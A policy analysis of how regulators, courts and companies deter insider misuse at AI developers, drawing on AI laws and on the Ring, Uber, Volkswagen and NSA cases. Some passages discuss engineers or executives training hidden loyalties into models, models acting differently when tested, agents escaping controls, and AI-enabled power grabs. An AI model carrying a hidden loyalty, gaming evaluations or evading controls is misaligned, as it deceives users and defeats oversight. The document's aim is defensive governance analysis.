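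Prediction markets are an unusually good place to test for deterrence, because Polymarket's trades are public. Researchers could count suspiciously accurate bets by new wallets on AI companies' announcements before and after Spagnuolo's arrest, and compare the change with that for bets on events no employee could know about in advance. A fall only in the bets on announcements would suggest deterrence, though insiders might instead have got better at hiding their bets. Attempts to copy model weights leave no comparable public record, but developers could privately make a similar comparison using their own logs of blocked transfers.

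## What can regulators do to the company and to the individual?

Regulators mostly act on the company. If an engineer secretly retrains a model, California's Attorney General may be able to seek a penalty from the developer, but the state's AI law gives him no claim against the engineer. The argument for penalising the company anyway is that a company that expects a penalty for staff misconduct will watch staff more closely and be more likely to catch them.

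### How a fine on the company reaches its staff

A fine gives a developer a financial reason to improve monitoring only if it is large enough, and likely enough, for the expected saving in fines to cover the cost. Suppose better monitoring would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of serious misuse from 10% to 4%, and that a regulator would detect half of all such incidents. If the fine is $1 million, the monitoring saves the developer an expected $30,000 a year. The fine would have to reach $100 million for the saving to cover the cost.

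Developers already have reasons to watch their staff, so fines need not be the only incentive. An engineer who steals model weights hurts the company directly, while one who reads users' conversations mostly hurts the users, who may never find out. A company that thinks only of money will therefore spend less on preventing snooping, and fines should add most where users bear the harm. Theft by a foreign state is a partial exception, because the damage could spread far beyond the company. The new AI laws, however, are mainly about catastrophes and have little to do with snooping.

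### What the AI laws punish

The four most relevant laws bind developers, not their employees:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | January 2027 |
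| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | August 2026 |

The American penalties apply only to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer with revenue of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. That is far more than the monitoring in the example above would cost, though regulators rarely impose the maximum. The legislature cut New York's penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

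An employee doesn't fit the definition of a developer in any of these laws. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, does count an individual as a "person" who can be a developer, but only if they trained a very large model and earned more than $500 million in a year. The Act also lets a developer argue that somebody else is responsible for a harm. A company could use its logs to argue that a rogue engineer was responsible, which gives it a modest incentive to keep good ones.

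The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its safety practices, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own published safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so breaking it is the violation most relevant to insiders.

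If a developer promises that two people must approve any copying of its weights and an engineer copies them alone, the state could seek a penalty for the broken promise, even if nobody was hurt and the theft itself was not reportable. A developer that promised only "appropriate access controls" would be much harder to pursue. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and RAISE require developers to describe a plan and follow it, but set no minimum standard for the plan. A cautious lawyer would therefore presumably advise a company to promise less.

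New York could tighten this without a new statute. The Department of Financial Services, which already regulates the state's banks and insurers, gets broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could use that power to ask developers for more information about insider incidents. It can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement identifying itself and its main owners.

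Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly commits its signatories to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Its measures include background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the insider commitment. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose how to show that it does.

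### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. New York dropped a similar idea before passing its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, identify material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

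An audit of controls has an advantage over a fine for incidents, because it can find fault with a company that never looked for misuse. An auditor who finds that nobody reviews the access logs has identified a problem even if no insider has yet exploited it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, so they presumably find its requirements acceptable.

The audit covers the safety framework, though, which addresses catastrophic risk, so an auditor might never check who can open users' conversations. Under the law, the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as public companies do with their accountants. Auditors who want next year's contract have some reason to be lenient, and the required disclosure of how they handle conflicts of interest may only partly correct this.

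### Gaps in the rules for internal models

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the 2025 AI laws and proposals that could keep regulators from noticing when an engineer builds a secret loyalty into a coding model that only the developer's staff use.

**Scope.** California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish the report that accompanies a new model for one they use only internally. Both states require large developers to plan for internal risks, but developers have to review safeguards only before "extensive" internal use, and the laws let them decide what counts as extensive. The EU AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial development shouldn't qualify for the exemption,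 but no court has tested this.

The laws mostly rely on assessments at fixed times, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March it may be substantially different, even though no single change was large enough to count as material under the company's own criteria. A saboteur could exploit this, since one more small adjustment would not stand out.

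To tell whether the law covers a model, a regulator needs to know what the model can do, but it often can't demand that information until it has established that the law applies. New York's registration rule identifies the developers but not their internal systems. Under the EU Code, a company must submit the detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market, so for a purely internal model the regulator mostly receives a general description of the company's procedures. By contrast, American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site.

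Of the remedies Kwon and Casper discuss, a duty to keep auditable records of every modification to a model is probably the most useful against insiders. It would help regulators learn that a change was made and help investigators work out who made it. The Illinois audit, which came six months after their paper, partly closes the information gap but does little about the other two.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

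No regulator appears to have penalised an AI developer for misuse by its own staff. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the European Commission had been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models for only four months.

Regulators acted mostly over AI agents that escaped their controls. After 15 states demanded records and tighter controls, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August under Alabama's consumer-protection law. California sued the company in November. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios described the subject of the investigation as AI safety, and the early reports did not mention misconduct by staff.

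On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force. But if a company falsely tells customers that it complies, the FTC could treat that as deception, as it has done with broken privacy promises for more than two decades.

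### Ring's employees and the customers' videos

The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, is the closest American precedent for penalising a developer whose staff read users' conversations. According to the complaint, Ring at one time let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch any customer's videos, and until July 2017 nothing stopped them from downloading and sharing them.

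Over several months that summer, one employee watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. He searched for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". A female colleague reported him, and her supervisor replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The report went further only after the supervisor noticed that the man was watching just "pretty girls", and Ring then dismissed him. In 2018 another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings.

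Ring learned of the first case from a colleague of the employee rather than through its own checks. It could not say how many other employees had done the same thing, because it had not monitored who watched what. The FTC used this as evidence that Ring had treated its customers unfairly by having no controls, so it did not have to prove each instance of spying.

Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier, but it agreed to pay $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds. Amazon took in about that much revenue every six minutes in 2022. The sum was small partly because the FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first breach of the ban on unfair practices, and because a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main way of recovering customers' money.

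The rest of the order was more demanding. Ring had to delete the videos it had reviewed unlawfully and any algorithms built from them. It also had to limit human review of videos and tell the FTC about any later unauthorised access. Breaking the order would be contempt of court, so a second offence would cost the company much more than the first.

The deletion requirement could worry an AI developer most. If staff had read users' conversations without permission and the company had then trained a model on them, an order like Ring's might require it to destroy the model. Retraining a large model would cost far more than the $5.8 million Ring had to pay, so developers have reason to consider this risk when deciding how much to spend on access controls.

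The Ring settlement should deter an individual engineer much less than it deters a company. The FTC did not name or sue the Ring employee, and the settlement came nearly six years after his snooping. The case therefore gives companies a reason to restrict access, which reduces the opportunity for misuse, but it adds no penalty for the individual beyond the dismissal he already risked.

### Orders that follow a person

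The FTC can also act against people who run a company. In 2022 it took action against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery business, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a hacker obtained the data of about 2.5 million customers. The company had learned of its weak security from an earlier incident in 2018.

The FTC's order against Drizly, finalised in January 2023, applies to Rellas even after he leaves the company. If he becomes the majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer responsible for information security at another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he has to set up a security programme there. He paid no fine and can work wherever he likes. But each violation could cost him more than $50,000, and any company thinking of hiring him can read the order.

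Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against the company but objected to naming Rellas, arguing that the agency was substituting its own judgement of corporate priorities for the company's. Her objection is reasonable for a chief executive who neglects one of many responsibilities. It is much weaker for someone who directs a covert change, and the FTC could impose the same kind of order on that person.

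Other regulators can pursue lower-ranking staff, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission did when it sued Michele Spagnuolo (section 6). British data-protection law is a better fit for snooping. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. The offence doesn't depend on whether the computer system allowed access, so an engineer at a London laboratory who used a support tool to read a former partner's chats out of curiosity could be guilty.

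However, the only punishment is a fine, which is often small. In 2022 Christopher O'Brien, a former health adviser in the English Midlands, pleaded guilty to looking at the medical records of 14 people he knew. The court ordered him to pay £250 to each of 12 patients, £3,000 in all. When the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, wanted a heavier sentence, it used the Computer Misuse Act. In 2018 Mustafa Kasim, an accident-repair worker, received a six-month prison sentence under that Act for using colleagues' logins to access thousands of customer records.

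Nagin's work suggests that even a modest penalty can deter where there was none before, so O'Brien's £3,000 penalty may have some effect. The public conviction may matter more than the money, because an employer can find it. But the offence requires that the data controller, which is the company, did not consent, and an executive who speaks for the company can give that consent himself.

### Bars and named managers in finance

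Financial regulators have the strongest powers over individuals. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar someone from working for a broker or an investment adviser, and can ask a court to stop them from running a public company. Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record in a free online database.

Britain goes further by assigning responsibility in advance. Since 2016, senior managers at banks have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Firms must certify each year that other staff in sensitive jobs are fit to do them. Before hiring for these roles, a bank must ask for references covering the previous six years, and the former employer must disclose findings of misconduct.

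The reference rule deals with a problem that AI companies have not solved. An insider who is quietly dismissed can go to a competitor that knows nothing about the dismissal. A similar rule for jobs with access to model weights would make dismissal a heavier penalty without requiring anyone to publish the person's name.

The regime can also affect chief executives. In 2016 Jes Staley, Barclays' chief executive, tried to have the bank's security team identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised an executive he had hired. In 2018 the British regulators fined him £642,430, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, fined the bank $15 million over the same affair, so at least one AI regulator has experience with executives who try to identify whistleblowers.

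Staley kept his job. Even before a discount for settling, the fine was only about 20% of his annual income, which a well-paid executive could afford.

### Should AI staff need a licence?

No American or European law lets a regulator bar someone from working on AI. A bar would be most useful against someone whom dismissal can't hurt. In the worked example in section 2, an insider who had already sold their shares and was about to resign faced an expected sanction of only $200,000, even when the chance of detection was 20%. If a regulator barred half of the insiders whom companies caught, and a bar cost each of them $4 million in future pay, this insider's expected sanction would rise to $600,000, more than the $500,000 they stood to gain.

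The calculation assumes that the person wants to keep working in AI in a country that respects the bar. That isn't true of a foreign agent who plans to go home, or of an engineer with an offer from a developer in a country that ignores American or British decisions. There are already several such countries.

A professional bar could also be misused. OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang on evidence that it hasn't published. If a company's finding were enough to put people on a register, the three might have lost their profession as well as their jobs. A regulator would need to hear the person's side and see the logs, and the person would need a right of appeal. This process would be slow, and some companies would not want to hand over the logs.

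Licensing everyone would be harder to justify than barring a few. It would burden thousands of researchers, and nobody agrees on what an AI engineer should have to know. It could also favour the big developers, which can afford the paperwork. A narrower scheme might cover only people who can copy weights, change a public model's instructions or use a helpful-only model. The access lists that companies already need for security would show who they are.

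Recording misconduct without barring the offender from the industry has had mixed results. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in a 2019 study that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. AI companies compete so fiercely for talent that they might be just as willing to hire people with misconduct records.

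### Making the company criminally liable

American law holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, if they meant to benefit the company at least in part. This rule rarely helps with covert misuse, because an engineer who sells a secret or spies on an ex is acting for himself, often at the company's expense.

Slabe (2026) proposes a new offence in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a certain threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

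Slabe's model is the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, which came into force in September 2025. A large organisation commits it if an employee or another associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The company has to prove it had those procedures because, as he puts it, "the onus sits where the evidence sits". Placing the burden there would be valuable in cases of insider misuse, where outsiders have great trouble getting logs.

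He wrote the proposal to address runaway agents, not dishonest staff, but it would cover some insiders too. If an employee used an unreleased model to attack a hospital, the AI's conduct would have caused the harm, and the developer would have to show what it had done to stop such an attack. The offence would not cover Dana, the engineer in section 5 who made a chatbot recommend her friend's mattresses, because that does no one serious harm. A version that covered her would have to drop the serious-harm threshold and, if it followed the British model, the requirement that she meant to benefit her employer.

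Slabe seems too confident that a lab that takes safety seriously would have little to worry about. Nobody has yet established what reasonable precautions against an insider at an AI company look like, and Anthropic has admitted that sophisticated insiders are beyond its current defences. A jury that knows how an attack happened will easily think of a control that would have stopped it. Slabe does reject strict liability, under which even a careful company would be guilty, because it would deter useful work and weaken the moral force of a conviction.

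He acknowledges that such offences rarely produce convictions, and says they are meant to change how the industry behaves. This is plausible where a company's lawyers can turn the offence into a checklist. But evidence of deterrence will be hard to collect, because there would be no cases whether the offence deterred misuse or prosecutors neglected it.

### Does punishment discourage looking?

Fines on companies can discourage monitoring, as can a duty to announce incidents (section 4). The law professor Jennifer Arlen set out the problem with fines in 1994.

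In this invented example, monitoring cuts the yearly chance of misuse from 20% to 10%, and the fine is $50 million. Without monitoring, the regulator learns of one incident in ten. With monitoring, the company finds 60% of incidents, and the regulator learns of all of those and one in ten of the rest.

| Policy | Calculation ($ million) | Expected fine per year |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 | $1 million |
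| Monitoring, full fine | 0.1 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 50) | $3.2 million |
| Monitoring, 90% discount for self-reporting | 0.1 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 50) | $0.5 million |

At the full fine, the company that watches its staff has half as much misuse as the company that doesn't, but pays more than three times as much. With a large discount for companies that report what they find, the company that watches its staff pays less. The Department of Justice already spares many companies that report promptly, as section 3 described, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office has offered similar encouragement to report since 2025.

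The discount has to be large. If it were only 50%, the expected fine with monitoring would be $1.7 million, still more than without monitoring. Even with a 90% discount, monitoring saves only $500,000 a year in fines, which wouldn't pay for a serious programme. A penalty for having no monitoring would add to the incentive without punishing discovery, and an auditor could establish the lack of monitoring without finding any misuse.

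Leniency could lead a company to accept small fines rather than take more care, or to report a junior engineer to protect a manager. American prosecutors try to prevent such scapegoating by requiring companies to identify everyone involved, but this is difficult to check when the company holds the records.

An engineer who knows that his employer earns a 90% discount by handing him over should be more afraid of getting caught, but a colleague who joined in reluctantly has less reason to confess internally, because the company will pass on the confession. A programme could also offer leniency to individuals, as cartel enforcers do, on the theory that each conspirator should worry that another will confess first. Covert misuse often has only one participant, so this would help mainly when somebody gave the order and others carried it out.

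### When an executive gives the order

Leniency, fines and internal discipline all depend on the company wanting to stop the insider. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is about the case in which it doesn't, because the insider is in charge. Forethought is mainly concerned with a future in which AI surpasses human experts and a leader uses it to seize power, and it considers senior executives the most significant insider threat in that setting.

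Today, an executive who wants to give a model a hidden loyalty needs engineers to do it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Forethought worries that AI systems will eventually do that work. A chief executive could then tell obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. No other human would have to know, so there might be no one who could report it under whistleblowing laws.

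Company discipline is weak at the top, where the suspect may control the investigation and can consent on the company's behalf. In principle, a board can dismiss the chief executive. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Although that dispute wasn't about covert misuse, it showed how little a board can do when employees and investors side with the chief executive.

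Fines on the company don't hurt an executive much either, unless he owns a lot of it. A founder with 40% of the shares bears $1.2 million of a $3 million fine, which is negligible to a billionaire, but €240 million of a €600 million fine. The European maximum might therefore deter an owner-executive better than most of the personal penalties described above, though it would also punish the other shareholders for his conduct.

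Forethought recommends security that would hold even against the most senior executives. Its suggestions include:

- dividing model development among separate teams, so that no one person controls every stage
- having several people review all the code used to develop a model
- giving outside auditors access to a model's internals, its training data and the history of changes to the code
- allowing access to models without safeguards only through a system that logs every use, or only with several people's approval
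- recording a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and keeping copies in several places, to reveal later tampering.

Some of these safeguards would slow researchers down, as Forethought admits, and a determined leader could abolish them. Forethought responds that abolishing an established safeguard would be conspicuous enough to warn others, and that a leader can't remove some checks, such as government oversight. This argument is more convincing if the safeguards exist before anyone wants to get rid of them.

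Regulators could add a personal risk for executives. Kwon and Casper list personal liability for those who knowingly misrepresent what internal systems can do or how the company uses them. American accounting law offers a model, having required the chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports since 2002. A chief executive who wilfully signs a false certificate faces up to 20 years in prison. Large AI developers already send California quarterly summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 doesn't require any executive to sign them personally.

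A certificate could state that, after reasonable inquiry, the executive knows of no undisclosed instruction or training meant to make a model favour a particular person or group. An executive who had ordered either would then have to lie in writing to a regulator, and could no longer say that the company had authorised it. An engineer given such an order would also know that the executive could go to prison for concealing it, which makes "I was told to" a worse excuse.

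The certificate would deter only if someone outside the company could show that it was false. Fingerprints of the model's weights could help if developers lodged them with an independent body, since weights altered later would no longer match. The fingerprints would not reveal a loyalty that the executive had ordered trained into the model before they were taken.

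## What did enforcement in other fields achieve?

Four cases of insider misconduct in other fields resemble things that AI staff might do. Uber employees looked up customers' journeys, Volkswagen engineers hid illegal behaviour in a product, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) spied on their romantic partners, and bank traders manipulated an interest rate that other people relied on. Three of the four cases led to criminal convictions, though courts later overturned some of them.

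### Uber's "God View"

Uber's internal tool God View showed the locations of its cars and waiting customers. In November 2014 the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan took an Uber to interview Josh Mohrer, who ran the company's New York business, and found him waiting for her. BuzzFeed reported that he had tracked her without permission (Gibson 2014, *Uber investigating top executive over privacy violations*). Customers couldn't see who had looked them up, so she might never have known about the tracking if he hadn't been there to meet her.

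Uber responded to the publicity that month by announcing that it had a strict policy against looking at customers' data without a business reason, and that it would monitor staff access continuously. By December it had built an automated system to do so. Fortune (2016) notes that Uber's competitor Lyft also updated its privacy policy around that time, after a report that a Lyft executive had looked up a journalist's data.

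The effect didn't last. The FTC (2017) alleged that Uber stopped using the system within a year and then, for more than nine months, rarely checked internal access. According to Mondaq, the FTC also alleged that Uber failed to follow up on automated alerts about possible improper access and for a time monitored access only to its own executives' accounts.

A former Uber investigator, Ward Spangenberg, swore in a court declaration that employees had been able to track politicians, celebrities and ex-partners. Other former security staff said Uber relied on employees' honesty and never properly enforced its policy, according to International Business Times' *Uber employees 'used tracking technology to stalk celebrities, politicians and ex-lovers'*. Uber denied Spangenberg's allegations but acknowledged it had dismissed "fewer than 10" people for improper access, 9to5Mac reports. Outsiders cannot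 tell whether that number was low because few employees snooped or because Uber was not checking for it.

Regulators punished the snooping lightly. New York's Attorney General reached a settlement with Uber in January 2016 that required it to restrict location data to designated employees, using technical controls and a formal approval process, according to the law firm Orrick (2016). The settlement's $20,000 penalty was for reporting a data breach late.

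The FTC's August 2017 settlement with Uber carried no fine either. As with Ring, it imposed duties on the company, backed by penalties of up to $40,654 per violation. The legal theory was different, because the FTC accused Uber of deceiving customers by promising to monitor its staff and then failing to do so.

That theory would fit an AI developer well. After the second Grok scandal, xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and round-the-clock monitoring. If a developer makes such a promise to win back its customers and drops it a year later, the FTC could bring a case without identifying a dishonest engineer. But the Uber order came almost three years after the original promise, and the monitoring had lapsed in the meantime. A developer's staff would notice such a lapse long before the regulator, because they know whether anyone still reads the logs.

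### The breach that Uber's security chief hid

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, joined Uber as chief security officer in 2015. The FTC was already investigating a 2014 breach, in which a hacker found a login key in public code and used it to download drivers' details. Sullivan helped answer the FTC's questions and testified under oath in November 2016.

Ten days after testifying, Uber's chief security officer learned that hackers had got in again, by much the same method, and had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return,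 the hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreements but kept the breach from Uber's general counsel. It stayed hidden for a year. In autumn 2017 a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked what had happened, and Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, dismissed him and made the breach public.

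Uber then settled with all 50 states and the District of Columbia for $148 million, much more than it had paid for the snooping. The FTC (2018) replaced its settlement with a tougher one, under which Uber could face penalties for failing to report certain future incidents. The new settlement, which received final approval in October 2018, requires outside assessments every two years for 20 years. The FTC still imposed no fine, because Uber had hidden the breach before the first settlement became final and so had not broken an existing order, as the law firm Mintz (2018) explains.

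Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, and in 2022 they agreed not to charge Uber, which admitted that its staff had concealed the breach. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* credits the new management's prompt disclosure, its spending on compliance and its help with the case against Sullivan. This is the kind of leniency described in section 7, and it carries the same danger that a company can avoid charges by helping to prosecute one person.

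Prosecutors charged Sullivan in August 2020, and a jury convicted him in October 2022 of two offences:

- **Obstructing a federal proceeding.** Prosecutors had to prove that an agency had a proceeding under way, that Sullivan knew about it, and that he corruptly tried to impede it.
- **Misprision of a felony**, which means knowing that somebody has committed a serious crime and concealing it. The crime here was the hackers' own breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

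Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison for Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*. In May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there had been no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), holding that a company can't make a crime lawful by signing a contract afterwards. He also argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything, but the court found that this made no difference because Uber did have a duty and he had caused the company to break it. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026, nearly ten years after the breach (*Order List*,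 2026).

Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes the case as probably the first prosecution of a security executive for mishandling a breach, and says that it divided security professionals. Some think security chiefs will now take the blame for decisions that a whole company made. Others think that lying to a regulator is a crime for anyone, and that Sullivan got off lightly. The judge seems to have leaned towards the second view. Dark Reading's *Judge Spares Former Uber CISO Jail Time Over 2016 Data Breach Charges* reports that he told Sullivan to let other security chiefs know "you got a break".

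For AI developers, the obstruction charge is the more useful precedent because it can apply to an executive who hides misuse even if the misuse itself is legal. If the FTC asked a developer whether staff had secretly altered its chatbot, and an executive approved a denial knowing it was false, prosecutors could charge the executive without having to decide whether the alteration was a crime. The FTC's investigation of AI developers (section 7) is already a federal proceeding, though it might not cover misuse by staff.

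Misprision would help much less, because it requires a completed felony and many hidden changes to a model are probably not felonies. The federal obstruction law that prosecutors used against Sullivan covers only federal proceedings, so they would need a different law to charge an executive who misled California's Attorney General.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory tests from clues such as the steering wheel staying still while the wheels turned. During a test, the car ran its pollution controls in full. On the road, it cut them back and emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device. It closely resembles a backdoor or secret loyalty in a model that behaves well during audits.

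According to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty, some employees objected in 2006 to its software for cheating emissions tests, and a supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught. Volkswagen eventually installed the software in around 11 million cars worldwide.

Outsiders discovered Volkswagen's excess diesel emissions by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars sold in America were clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

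The university published the results in May 2014, but Volkswagen did not confess for another 16 months. It blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for repairs. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars, found that they still polluted, and refused to approve the next year's models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his supervisors and told the regulator that the cars behaved differently in tests. The company formally admitted it two weeks later.

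Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Including buybacks, repairs and lawsuits, the scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

American courts also sent two employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer who helped to develop the software, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who managed the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years for his part in misleading regulators. The FBI arrested him at Miami airport as he was returning from a family holiday. Several more senior colleagues stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

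German courts took longer. In May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced two of them to prison, for four and a half years and for two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. All four could appeal. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive who resigned when the scandal broke, denies wrongdoing. His trial opened in 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health.

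Environmental groups cite the case to show that regulators should test products in real use and not trust a manufacturer's laboratory demonstrations. Lawyers cite it as proof that courts will imprison engineers who follow orders. Schmidt went to prison even though he told his judge that he had followed a script his superiors had approved.

The testing lesson applies only partly to public AI models. Researchers can question a chatbot as ordinary users do, much as the West Virginia team drove on ordinary roads, and compare its answers with those it gives in formal evaluations. But the team could compare its results with a legal limit. If a chatbot praises one airline 20% more often in daily use than in tests, no rule determines whether that is too much. Some models can also recognise a test without being taught to, so a gap between test and everyday behaviour wouldn't prove that an engineer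 had caused it deliberately.

The lesson applies poorly to models that a developer uses only internally. The researchers could test a Volkswagen without anyone's permission, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

Fining Volkswagen also made sense because the software had helped it to sell cars. An AI company would be in the same position if its chief executive ordered a hidden bias in the company's favour. But if an engineer secretly added an advertisement for a friend, the company would be closer to a victim, and a multi-billion-dollar fine would punish shareholders for a scheme that gained them nothing.

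The Volkswagen scandal did not stop every other manufacturer from cheating. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, later admitted submitting false emissions data to American regulators from 2010 until 2019. It continued for about four years after Volkswagen was exposed, through the guilty plea and both American prison sentences, and its managers almost certainly knew about the case. Hino is only one company, though, and others may have stopped quietly, so its example doesn't show whether the scandal deterred manufacturers in general.

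### Analysts who spied on their partners

The NSA collects foreign communications, and its analysts can search them. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Senator Chuck Grassley asked how often staff had deliberately abused that power. George Ellard, the agency's inspector general, replied with a letter listing 12 proven cases since the start of 2003 and what happened to each person (NSA, 2013). Complete lists of an organisation's known insider misuse are rare.

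Most of the cases involved lovers or spouses. One woman found an unfamiliar number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and used the system to collect calls, which picked up her husband's voice. A man listened to foreign women's calls over about five years. An analyst searched for six of an ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise. Staff nicknamed this LOVINT, after official abbreviations such as SIGINT (signals intelligence).

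The letter shows how each case surfaced:

| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person confessed, or a polygraph (lie detector) test revealed it | 5 |
| A review of the search logs | 4 |
| A partner's suspicion, which a colleague reported | 1 |
| The agency discovered it, method unclear | 2 |

Log reviews found misuse much faster than other methods did. One caught the analyst who searched six email addresses after four days, and the other three caught misuse the same year it happened. Another man admitted in 2011, just before a routine polygraph, to a search he had made in 2004. The man who listened to women's calls was caught only because one of the women grew suspicious.

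Most of the 12 faced little punishment. Ellard recorded six referrals to the Department of Justice and no prosecutions. Two civilians received reprimands, one with a ten-day suspension. Seven left before the agency had disciplined them, five by resigning and two by retiring. The Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) exaggerates a little in saying that nearly every offender was allowed to retire before being disciplined. The three military members could not simply resign. Two lost rank and half their pay for two months, without a criminal trial, and the third lost his access.

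The worked example in section 2 assumed a 20% chance of conviction once a company catches someone. At that rate, the chance of no convictions in 12 cases would be about 7%, so 20% is probably too high for snooping.

Techdirt's *Details Reveal NSA Track Record Of Flagrant Abuse, Failed Audits* (2013) concludes that the NSA's audits failed and that hardly anyone was held to account, whereas the agency's defenders had argued that its safeguards worked because there was no deliberate abuse. The blogger at emptywheel (2013) points out that about half of the offenders seem to have worked for other agencies with access to the same systems, which may matter to AI companies that give contractors access.

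Both sides are arguing from detected cases. Twelve in a decade is very few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, if that is close to the true number. But if the logs had been enough to detect nearly every case, the polygraph should have revealed few others.

The NSA cases are the best available comparison for staff who read users' conversations, though they are partly discouraging. The NSA vets its staff, tells them that it audits their searches and can polygraph them. American law forbids most private employers to require lie-detector tests, with narrow exceptions such as investigations into a specific loss. An AI developer would therefore lack the polygraphs that exposed several of the 12 cases and would have to detect more misuse through its logs.

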